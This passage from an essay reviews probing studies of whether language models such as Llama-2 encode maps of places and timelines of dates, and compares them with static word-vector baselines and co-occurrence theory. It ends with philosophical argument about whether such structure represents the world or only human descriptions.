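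Text seems to be a poorer guide to which things have which colours. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue that *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition of typical animal colors*. One likely reason is that sighted people seldom mention what anyone can see, such as that a crow is black. They do need phrases like "reddish purple" and "bluish green" when a single colour word isn't precise enough, and these phrases indicate which hues are next to each other.

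## Places and dates: what probes recover and how much word associations explain

Newspapers contain similar clues about cities. Memphis probably appears with Nashville more often than with Chicago, because more events involve both. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested whether such clues, taken together, are enough to reconstruct a map. They looked at 50 large US cities in samples from three American newspapers of the mid-1990s, each sample three to five million words long.

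They first counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph, then compressed the table of counts to 300 numbers per word. Two cities can then have similar numbers because they appear in similar paragraphs, even if no paragraph mentions both. A program then placed the cities on a flat sheet so that similar ones lay close together. Neither step used coordinates, but one axis of the sheet correlated with longitude (0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper) and the other with latitude (0.32 to 0.44). Counting how often two names occurred within a few words of each other gave comparable results, though it took a collection of text 250,000 times as large.

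These maps are rough and give only relative positions. A mirror image of a map would fit the similarities equally well, so the method cannot determine which end is north. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) nevertheless argues that maps can come from language without any spatial computation.

Louwerse and Zwaan also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the same cities on a nearly blank sheet. In five of six comparisons, one for each newspaper and axis, the newspaper map correlated better with the students' average map than with the real one. The differences are small, and a score that combines both axes shows no consistent advantage for either map. Even in this simple case, the text matched people's beliefs about where the cities are about as well as it matched their actual locations.

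Neural language models did not do much better at first. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) put 3,527 city names into sentences such as "She moved to X" and fitted linear probes to the activations of several models. The average error on held-out cities was 3,077 km for the larger version of BERT, 4,498 km for GPT-2 and 3,447 km for Word2Vec, a static word embedding from 2013. Probes fitted to shuffled coordinates missed by about 6,900 km, so these models all contained some geographical information, but only enough to get the continent roughly right. Liétard and colleagues concluded that models that process context were not significantly better than Word2Vec.

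### Probing Llama-2

The largest model in that study had 345 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used pretrained Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, along with smaller pretrained Pythia models. Williams mistakenly writes that they trained the models on a tailored dataset about places and dates. They used the datasets only to fit and test the probes. The difference matters because a map-like arrangement would be no surprise in a model that had just been trained on locations.

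Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through a model and recorded the activation vector of its last token at every layer. In "Lake of the Ozarks", this token is the last piece of "Ozarks", when the model has processed the whole name. They then fitted linear probes by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. The table gives R² on held-out names, using activations from 60 per cent of the way through each model.

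| Dataset | Names | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

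Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher for larger models. Small neural network probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made little difference, so the location seems to be in the activations whether or not the prompt includes that request. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

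*There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) extends the finding to a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its probe predicted positions in three-dimensional space, which avoids the jump in longitude between 180 degrees east and 180 degrees west. The predictions missed by 535 miles on average, measured through the Earth. This average excludes about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model had named the wrong country for them.

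Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked for dates and places without fitting a probe. They took the vectors that commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and Google produce for whole texts, subtracted the vectors of a few late texts from those of a few early ones, and ranked other texts along the resulting direction. The ranking gave a meaningful chronological order, and the same method worked for geography. Some of the texts were State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. Presidents talk about the events of their day, so word associations may well explain much of the ordering of those addresses.

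### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a high score might not mean that the model contains a map. Suppose that a model has a separate direction u_c for each country c, at right angles to the others, and that a place's activation vector h has a component of 1 along its own country's direction and 0 along the rest. A probe can then use the coefficients

w = Σ_c (average latitude of c) · u_c

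so that w · h gives the average latitude of the country in which the place lies. The probe would draw a fair map of the world, but the model would contain only a list of which places belong to which country. Poland's direction need be no closer to Germany's than to Peru's. In that case there would be no structural correspondence between the arrangement of the countries in the model and their arrangement on Earth, and all the geometry would come from the coordinates that the researchers supplied.

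To test for this, they fitted each probe without one country, then used it to predict the locations of places in that country. They measured the proximity error. For each place, this is the proportion of other places whose predictions land closer to its true position than its own prediction does. Perfect predictions score 0 and random ones 0.5. For Llama-2 70B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out, which is still far better than chance. Predictions for the left-out countries tended to be in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance.

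Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself encodes location, but accept that a hierarchy of groups could produce the same result. For example, if the model also has a direction for Eastern Europe, a probe trained without any Polish cities can still place Warsaw near Prague and Budapest. The probe did worse within New York, with an error of 0.43 for a borough left out of its training.

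They also checked whether the probes used separate directions for different kinds of places. When they left out one kind of entity, such as a type of landmark, the error for places worldwide rose only from 0.11 to 0.15. This is good evidence that the probes use the same directions for cities and natural features, but those directions could still represent countries.

### The same probes on static word vectors

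None of these tests shows how well a model that ignores context would do on the same names. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) makes that comparison for the worldwide places and the historical figures, using the original split between fitting and testing. It represents each name as the average of its words' vectors from one of three static word embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec or fastText. Across the three embeddings, R² for latitude, longitude and year of death was between 0.42 and 0.59. Barenholtz's probes on Llama-2 7B reached about 0.88 on coordinates and 0.78 on year of death, close to the published values.

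Averaged word vectors account for roughly half of the variance. Part of the remaining gap comes from ambiguous names. The vector for "Victoria" mixes a queen, an Australian state and a Canadian city, and averaging it with the vector for "Lake" does little to locate the lake in East Africa. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for the subject of each Wikipedia article. The next table covers only the 5,984 held-out places and 4,707 held-out people that have such a vector. These are somewhat easier for every method.

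| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | Order within countries, latitude / longitude | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 |
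| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates, and their R² for year of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. But Pythia's median error on coordinates is half that of the article vectors. R² depends on squared errors, so a few huge mistakes can cancel out many good predictions. Pythia's predictions must therefore usually be closer to the truth but occasionally very far from it, perhaps when they give the location of a different place with the same name.

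Barenholtz also looked for the words that might carry the signal in GloVe. Names of places further east lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west lie closer to the names of American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". No single word is very informative (the strongest correlations with a coordinate are about 0.45), and none of these words specifies a location. But a probe can add up thousands of such associations, including some, like the spelling habits of the people who write about a place, that have very little to do with where it is.

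### What a map should do that sorting cannot

Barenholtz compared all of these vectors with a predictor that uses only a place's country and predicts that country's average coordinates. It scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the language models.

A predictor can get a high R² for latitude from each city's country alone, as six cities show. The latitudes of Kraków, Warsaw and Gdańsk are about 50.1, 52.2 and 54.4 degrees, and those of Seville, Madrid and Bilbao are about 37.4, 40.4 and 43.3. If a predictor gives 52.2 for every Polish city and 40.4 for every Spanish one, its squared errors add up to about 27. The squared distances from the overall average of 46.3 add up to about 238, so R² is 0.89. That is as high as Llama-2's, even though the predictor gives Kraków and Gdańsk the same latitude.

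Coarse predictions of dates also get a high R². A predictor that gets only the century of someone's death right has an R² of 1.00 after rounding, since the dataset covers nearly three thousand years. The release dates of songs, films and books span only 1950 to 2020, but if they were spread evenly over those 70 years, a predictor that got only the decade right would still have an R² of 1 − 10²/70², or 0.98.

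A map should also give the right relations between places in the same country, such as that Gdańsk is north of Kraków and roughly how far. Similarly, a timeline should put Galileo's death in 1642 before Descartes's in 1650, though both fall in the same century. To test this, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates and correlated what was left. The results are in the "order within countries" column. Llama-2's 0.36 for latitude is well above GloVe's 0.07, but its predictions still explain only about 13 per cent of the differences in latitude between places in the same country. Within centuries, no averaged word vectors or language model exceeded 0.12 on the full set of people. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, which removes all order within countries, R² for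 latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, so that order was evidently too noisy to improve the score.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) gives another reason to think that sorting is a large part of what Llama-2 does. A normal probe has a fixed target, such as latitude, whereas Modell's method also learns which functions of location or date the activations encode most accurately. Llama-2 7B encodes several functions more accurately than the coordinates or dates themselves. Its activations trace out curved surfaces and lines, on which many US states and all the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s are approximately separable. This doesn't show that the model has a feature for each state, because Modell rotated the functions in a way that favours localised ones. But the result fits a map made of patches better than one with two evenly graded axes.

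A map should also help with regions without labelled examples. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that generalizing to such regions is different from remembering familiar places. The study trained several newer models on coordinates and descriptions from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. Models that received the coordinates as text were best at recovering descriptions of places in the training data, but models that received them in a continuous numerical form did better in parts of the city left out of that data.

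Barenholtz ran a version of this test that left out a whole continent when fitting the probes, which is much harder than leaving out a single country whose neighbours remain. The probes failed for every kind of vector, with an R² below zero. For European places, half of the latitudes predicted from Llama-2 were wrong by more than 34 degrees, about the difference in latitude between Warsaw and Timbuktu. GloVe was only slightly worse, at 38 degrees.

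If Llama-2's map is curved like a globe, that could explain the probe's errors in longitude but not those in latitude. The direction that leads east in Poland leads west in the middle of the Pacific, so a linear formula fitted to one side of the globe can give the wrong longitudes on the other. Latitude, however, increases steadily towards the North Pole on every side. The probe may also have missed a latitude direction that does exist, because it can fit the places in its training data by adding up features for countries, and nothing in the fitting favours a direction that would also work for Europe. The result therefore doesn't prove that Llama-2 has no map, but it removes one of the main reasons for thinking that it has one.

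### What the language models add

The language models still did better than the static vectors, and combining the tokens of a name does not fully explain the difference. Averaging Llama-2's starting vectors over all the tokens of a name gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the static embeddings. The rise to 0.88 comes from processing in the later layers. For colour, by contrast, the match with perceived similarity was often best before the model had done any processing. Much of the improvement consists in putting places in the right country, which is difficult when the name is ambiguous, though it falls short of mapping their locations.

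The evidence of order within countries is also better than the table shows. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function of the country label could predict. A new probe could then no longer predict where in the world a place was (R² fell to about 0.01). But it ordered places within their countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe probably made little use of this information because errors about the country added much more to the total error it was trained to minimise.

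When Barenholtz also removed whatever the averaged word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 contains a moderately good ordering of places within countries, and most of it cannot be predicted linearly from ordinary word vectors. This is the most map-like part of the evidence, though the ordering could also come from sorting places into smaller groups, such as provinces.

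For dates, the language models kept a small advantage over static vectors even when the probe had to predict a period it had not seen. Barenholtz divided the years of death into five periods and left each out in turn. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but below zero for the static vectors. Three of the five periods lie between others, so the probe should be able to predict them if the model has even a rough timeline. An R² of 0.19 suggests that Llama-2's timeline is very rough.

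The comparison also favours the article vectors. Wikipedia2Vec is given the right article for every name, whereas a language model has to identify which Victoria or Paris is meant from the name alone. Wikipedia2Vec was also trained on Wikipedia, the source of many of the names and coordinates in the datasets. Barenholtz therefore treats the article vectors as proof that fixed associations can carry this much information once the referent is settled, not as a fair competitor. The largest model in the reanalysis was Llama-2 7B, so the 70-billion-parameter version, or a model from 2026, could have a finer map.

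Barenholtz argues only that accurate probes and success on held-out names do not show that language models have a model of the world, not that they lack one. The comparison does not cover causal evidence. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama-2 7B and, by adjusting its activity, could change the decade the model gave for a famous song. Static vectors cannot provide a baseline for that experiment because they have no later processing that could use a date.

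## How the statistics of text produce circles, lines and maps

Static word embeddings learn only from which words occur near each other, yet probes recover about half the variance in latitude and longitude from them. Language models also tend to arrange the months in a circle and the years along a curved line. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace all these patterns to one regularity: how often two months, years or places occur together in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in time or space.

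### From word counts to vectors

Let P_i be the probability of finding word i at a random point in a collection of text, and P_ij the probability of finding i and j close together. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would be about P_i times P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M is a table that compares these two quantities for every pair of words:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

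The entry is 0 if the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they do so three times as often. It lies between −2 and 2.

An embedding method such as Word2Vec gives each word a vector w_i, and training brings the product w_i · w_j close to M_ij. The vectors have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so they cannot reproduce the whole table. They capture its strongest patterns, which are its leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector φ assigns one number to each word, and multiplying it by M only stretches it by some factor λ, its eigenvalue. The larger λ is, the more of the table the pattern accounts for. To a good approximation, the coordinates of word i are

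w_i = (√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …)

So far this applies to any words, but for words such as the months, Karkada and colleagues also assume that M_ij depends only on the distance between i and j. The entry for January and February is therefore the same as the entry for June and July. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both words along the calendar by the same amount leaves the entry unchanged. The symmetry roughly holds in Wikipedia, where the association between two months falls about exponentially as the interval between them grows. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked the symmetry on a smaller sample of Wikipedia and found that the interval alone accounted for 87 per cent of the variation among pairs of months.

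### Four seasons on a circle

An example with four seasons and invented numbers shows how the circle arises. Each season's entry with itself is 1, its entry with each neighbouring season is 0.5, and its entry with the opposite season is 0.2.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
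| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row repeats the one above it, moved one place to the right. The eigenvectors of any table like this are waves.

The flattest wave is the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1). Multiplying it by any row gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5, so its eigenvalue is 2.2. The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) goes up and down once a year. Multiplying it by the winter row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and multiplying it by the spring row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so its eigenvalue is 0.8. The same wave shifted by one season, (0, 1, 0, −1), has the same eigenvalue. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) goes up and down twice a year, and its eigenvalue is 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2.

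The constant pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so it disappears when we subtract the average vector, as researchers normally do before plotting. To get the other coordinates, we scale each pattern to length 1 and multiply it by √λ:

| Season | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Summer | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
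| Autumn | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The first two columns place the seasons in order on a circle of radius 0.63. The third adds a small ripple that lifts winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, bending the circle into a saddle. The circle and the order of the seasons arise because neighbouring seasons have larger entries than opposite ones, without either being specified in the calculation.

The twelve months work the same way, with more waves. If the association falls off exponentially, a wave of frequency k has an amplitude proportional to

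a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where σ is larger the more slowly the association falls off. Faster waves therefore have smaller amplitudes, which is why a plot of the two leading components shows a plain circle. Storan and colleagues compared the predicted positions of the months with their actual ones on the first four components. The average cosine similarity was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months.

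### Lines, ripples and maps

Years run in a line instead of wrapping round as months do, so 1700 and 2020 are at opposite ends. The same assumption still produces waves, but they no longer have to complete whole cycles. The first component mostly rises from the earliest years to the latest, while the second is high in the middle and low towards both ends. Plotted against each other, they form a horseshoe, and the later components add ripples. Any long sequence whose neighbours occur together would produce such a curve, so a curved timeline in a language model does not show that the model has learned anything special about history. But the years of the two world wars depart from the theory, making kinks in the curve because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them.

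On a map, the waves run in two dimensions. The leading components change slowly from one side of the country to the other, and later ones alternate over shorter distances. Karkada and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 48 contiguous US states. Because the states don't form a regular grid, the expected waves have no simple formula, so the researchers computed them numerically from the distances between the states. They found similar slow waves in word embeddings and in two Google models, the small language model Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, which turns whole texts into vectors.

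This evidence is weaker than the evidence for months. Karkada and colleagues chose the two parameters of the distance curve by eye and judged the match by how similar the maps look. They also left out Gemma's first component, which mostly picked out states with two-token names, such as West Virginia.

A rival account predicts something similar. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, assume that co-occurrence depends on distance in a tree of categories, in which owls are birds and birds are animals. They prove that the leading components then separate broad categories before narrower ones. In their example, one component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They confirmed this in word embeddings and found much the same in the vectors that a Gemma model uses to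 score possible next tokens.

Places also belong to a tree of continents, regions and countries. If place names occurred together according to their distance in that tree, the leading components would separate continents first and then regions, much as slow waves across a map would. So the leading components alone can't show whether Llama-2 has a map or a sorted list of countries.

### Why a linear probe can read the coordinates

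A probe for the year has to turn these waves into a number that rises steadily. A linear probe can do this because it computes a weighted sum, and a suitable weighted sum of waves approximates almost any function, including a straight line. When the probe can use more components, it can include faster waves and its error is smaller.

Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on this error for idealised sequences that wrap round. Let ε² be the share of the variance that the best probe leaves unexplained, so that R² is 1 − ε². With r components and a large number of items in one dimension,

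ε² ≤ 12 / (π² (r − 1))

Eleven components therefore guarantee an R² of about 0.88. In two dimensions the error falls only with the square root of r, so the same guarantee takes about 100 components, still far fewer than the thousands of dimensions in a language model.

The guarantee covers only the items used for fitting. To test the prediction, Karkada and colleagues fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on the rest. As the number of components increased, the error on the fitted years declined as predicted. When it reached 60, the probe could match those years exactly, but its error on the other years rose sharply. A penalty on large weights prevented this rise.

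The theory may also help explain why probes place cities in the right part of the world much better than they order them within a country. The slow waves that separate distant regions have the largest amplitudes, so they stand out most clearly from everything else the vectors encode. Distinguishing two cities in the same country, such as Kraków and Gdańsk, takes faster waves, which have smaller amplitudes and are harder to separate from noise.

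### Deleting the months

The months can form a circle even without data on how often they occur with each other, although the derivation seems to make the circle depend on that data. Karkada and colleagues took the table for Wikipedia and set every entry for a pair of months to 0, as if months occurred together no more often than chance predicts. They then computed new vectors with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their new vectors came close to the original entries.

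The information must have come from other words. "Ski" goes with December more than with August, and "beach" the other way round. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable, a quantity that does not appear in the table but explains its entries. Here it is the time of year, t. Each word i has a time t_i at which it is most common, and its frequency at other times is

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t_i))

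where g is positive near the word's own time, negative far from it, and zero on average. If the words are otherwise independent, then

P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) = 1 + the average over t of g(t − t_i) g(t − t_j)

The right-hand side depends only on the distance between t_i and t_j, so translation symmetry now follows and no longer has to be assumed.

Suppose "January" and "ski" are both 1.8 times as common as usual in passages about winter, 0.2 times as common in passages about summer, and average in spring and autumn. They will then occur together 1.32 times as often as expected by chance, which is the average of 1.8², 1, 0.2² and 1. "Beach", with the opposite pattern, will occur with "January" only 0.68 times as often as expected by chance. These two ratios are enough to place January near "ski" and far from "beach". If July has the reverse pattern, the two months end up on opposite sides even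 if no passage mentions both.

The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words. Deleting the entries that pair months with each other changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, so the leading patterns hardly change. Karkada and colleagues also tried a table with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. This was enough to recover the order of the months even with the month-to-month entries deleted. The words "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, did not help.

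*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in small neural networks. Each network had to compress a list of which of 10,000 words appeared in a passage, then reconstruct the list. The months formed a circle, and "December" helped the network to reconstruct "Christmas". Such statistics don't always produce a circle, though. In a simpler experiment, Prieto and colleagues gave networks 12 artificial features that were correlated in a circle, like the months. When a network had fewer than six internal units, it arranged the features in a circle. With somewhat more, a network with a non-linear output placed them in opposing pairs, and with 12 units it stored each one separately and the circle disappeared. The correlations were the same throughout, so whether a circle forms also depends on how much room the network has. Language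 models may be short of room, because they have to represent far more features than they have dimensions.

### Larger models and the effect of context

The proofs concern word embeddings, but the months and years also formed shapes close to the predicted ones in Gemma 2 2B. A language model uses context as well, so it could have arranged the months quite differently.

Some of the discrepancies have obvious causes. Gemma 2 2B splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have more similar vectors than their dates would suggest. "May" is out of place in word embeddings because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the components. Gemma also misplaces "May" when the word appears alone. In the prompt "The month of the year is May", the word's vector gradually moves towards its proper place on the circle through the layers. The theory does not explain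 this correction, since it gives each word only one vector.

The night sky is a harder case. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models phrases to complete, such as "the closest constellation to X is", for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, probes could find the positions on a sphere of objects left out of the probes' training, with R² reaching 0.65 to 0.85. When the prompts were about other matters, such as an object's temperature or discoverer, the sphere almost vanished from the leading components. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also asked how well co-occurrence could explain their result.

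Storan and colleagues tried to answer them by extending the theory to spheres. They built word vectors from four books for stargazers, and the objects fell roughly into their true positions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. But this result is much less surprising given that they picked those four books out of 24 because objects close in the sky tended to occur together in them. In their general sample of Wikipedia, co-occurrence had essentially no relation to position in the sky, probably because words like "Cancer" and "Phoenix" usually mean something else there. Unlike a table of word counts, a language model can work out from the prompt that "Cancer" is a constellation.

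In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) calculated how much each common token attends to each other token on average, for each attention head. They used these averages and the model's own weights to predict how the tokens' average vectors change from layer to layer. For GPT-2, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors stayed above 0.9 through the middle layers. The predictions got worse when they replaced average attention with co-occurrence counts. Early in training, they could replace the attention in three Pythia models with its averages without making the models worse at predicting text, but later in training they could not. So simple word statistics probably account for more of what a model learns at first than of what it does in the end.

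### A map learned from moves

Some maps can't come from associations between words. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small models trained on the moves of a random walker on a grid, where the only tokens are left, right, up and down. In the simplest version, the walker must be back at its starting point after exactly 20 moves, and the model predicts each move from up to eight earlier ones.

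No token stands for a place, but the walker's position affects which move is likely to come next. After "right, up, right, down", the walker is two squares to the right of the start with 16 moves left. The next move has a 32 per cent chance of being left, 25 per cent each of being up or down, and 19 per cent of being right. "Up, right, down, right" leads to the same square with the same number of moves left, so the probabilities are the same. The position and the number of moves left are the only information about the past that a perfect predictor needs.

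The transformers, the type of network used in modern language models, learned to compute this. Their first attention layer averages all the moves so far, weighting them almost equally. The vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down, so the average gives the walker's displacement divided by the number of moves. The layer also encodes the number of moves. Together, these quantities accounted for 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in the activations.

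In a second version, the walker had two possible destinations, and in a third, the grid had obstacles. Well-trained models learned almost the same map in all three versions. Their later layers transformed this map into probabilities for the next move, which differed between versions.

The map contains more information than is needed to predict the next move. The obstacles left three squares from which the walker could go only up or down, with the same probabilities from each. Yet the models represented these squares differently after the first attention layer, which is evidence against the idea that their internal states represent only next-token probabilities. But the squares differ in which moves are likely several steps later, so the map could represent future moves rather than the grid.

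Recurrent networks, which have no attention layers, predicted just as well. Probes could find position and time in them too, but mixed with other information, and no separate stage looked like a map. The statistics of the moves therefore determine what a good predictor has to track, but not how clearly that information appears in its geometry. The grid is tiny, and the study did not test the models on new kinds of walks.

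### Cause and content

If how often words occur together depends on the distance between the times or places they name, the resemblance between the vectors and the calendar or the map is not accidental. It could still be derivative in Williams's sense, holding only through the statistics of text.

The deletion test is evidence against one simple version of this worry, that the vectors only record how often months occur together. The edited table contained no association between any two months, but the vectors computed from it still placed January near February and far from July. That arrangement matches the calendar, not the month pairs in the table. The vectors may still only record how the months are associated with "ski", "beach" and thousands of other words.

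Calling the time of year a latent variable also leaves open whether that variable is the Earth's position in its orbit or the time of year that writers have in mind. The equations need only a quantity that cycles and changes how often words occur, and either would do. In English text, "December" probably occurs with "ski" because of the weather in the northern hemisphere and with "Christmas" because of a human custom, but the mathematics is the same for both.

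The derivation also works when the regularity lies in the training sequences themselves. Storan and colleagues applied it to the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach, and correctly predicted that the chord vectors would form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how keys are related. That circle reflects how Bach used chords, and we don't need to look for anything else that it maps. Because the derivation covers both chords and months, we can't use it alone to determine which vectors are about something beyond the data. Whether a structure that comes from human descriptions can be about the world is a separate question.

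The theory also does not cover what a model does with the geometry. Nava and Wyart note that a tree-like arrangement of categories need not serve any function specific to hierarchies. A model may also give accurate answers about a structure that its leading components barely show. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the only model in which Berdnikov and Liokumovich found hardly any sphere, but when they asked it for coordinates directly, it placed over 70 per cent of the objects within one degree of their true positions. Conversely, a model with a perfect circle of months need not use it to work out which month comes five months after November.

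## Whether structure inherited from human describers can be about the world

The statistics of text go a long way towards explaining why a language model's vectors form circles and maps. From there it seems a short step to conclude that the vectors are about text, or about the people who wrote it, and not about the world. The argument for this conclusion has three premises:

1. The statistics of text explain how a text-trained model's vectors are arranged.
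2. The ways in which people perceive and describe things explain those statistics.
3. A structure represents whatever explains its arrangement.

If all three are true, the vectors represent human descriptions. Someone who holds this view can accept every result on cities, dates and colours, and conclude that people evidently describe the world quite accurately.

Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, defends the related view that language models model a collection of text and lack the human capacities that produced it. His main argument is that human language relies on structures richer than ordered lists, which transformers can't process. If he is right, this limits how models represent things but doesn't settle what they represent, since a list can represent cities as well as words.

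### How much the text explains

A text-trained model starts with random weights, so only text could have arranged its city vectors like a map. The first premise is therefore true if "the statistics of text" covers every pattern in the training data. If the phrase means simple counts of which words occur together, the premise is only partly true, because Llama-2 orders places within countries better than static word embeddings do.

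Even for static embeddings, the result depends on which words occur together in the text. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, controlled these co-occurrences and found that traditional word-vector models could reproduce a map only if the place names themselves occurred together. When Karkada and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences between month names, the months still formed a circle because seasonal words made up for the loss, but a controlled text may contain no similar words for places.

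Language models can also work out relations that a text leaves unstated. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that models with more than about ten billion parameters did this even for invented names. If a text says that Gdańsk is north of Warsaw and Warsaw is north of Kraków, such a model can infer that Gdańsk is north of Kraków. "Descriptions" must therefore include what they imply as well as what they state. The models mostly stored links between pairs and combined them when a question required it, rather than placing everything in one coordinate system beforehand. When Qin and colleagues altered the stored links, the models behaved as if they had false memories.

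The second premise is true but incomplete, because what people write depends partly on what the world is like. If Warsaw lay on the Baltic, people would write about its harbour, and the model's vector for Warsaw would be different. Some text hardly depends on human perception. A tide table, for example, comes from gauge readings and a formula, without anyone needing to look at the sea.

### Where the explanation stops

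The argument depends mostly on its third premise. As it stands, that premise implies that the vector for "Warsaw" represents far too much, because the city's location, the surveyors' instruments, people's beliefs, the training text and the training algorithm all help to explain the vector. The argument needs a reason to single out the descriptions as what the vector represents.

One possible reason is that the text screens off everything before it. Let L be the city's location, B people's beliefs about it, T the training text and V the vector. They form a chain, L → B → T → V, and once the text is fixed, the location makes no further difference:

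P(V | T, L) = P(V | T)

If someone moved Warsaw to the coast but left every document unchanged, training would produce the same vector for Warsaw. So perhaps the vector is about the text rather than the city.

But the text screens off beliefs as well:

P(V | T, B) = P(V | T)

If everyone changed their minds about Warsaw without changing what they had written, the vector for Warsaw would stay the same. This reasoning therefore implies that the vectors represent only strings of tokens, not how people perceive or think of things. Applied to vision, it would imply that people see only patterns of light.

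A structure also doesn't always represent what explains its arrangement. On a Mercator world map, Greenland looks about as large as Africa, although Africa is about 14 times larger. The projection formula explains why Greenland looks so large, but the map represents Greenland rather than the formula.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* draws the lesson that a state's function depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it, and not only on what produced it. If so, tracing the vectors back to human descriptions leaves their content open. (Training might give them a function, but which one is a separate matter.)

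### Seeing, being told and copying

Someone who still thinks that text keeps a model's features from being about the world can point to a difference between seeing a mug and reading about one. A person who misjudges where the mug is will miss it when they reach, and can look again from another side. During training, only the next token that somebody wrote corrects a text-trained model, so if every text made the same mistake about Warsaw, training would reinforce it.

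This is a real difference in how mistakes come to light. It is less clear that the difference affects content, because people also have many beliefs they can't check this way. Someone who knows the date of the Battle of Hastings only from testimony still has a belief about the battle.

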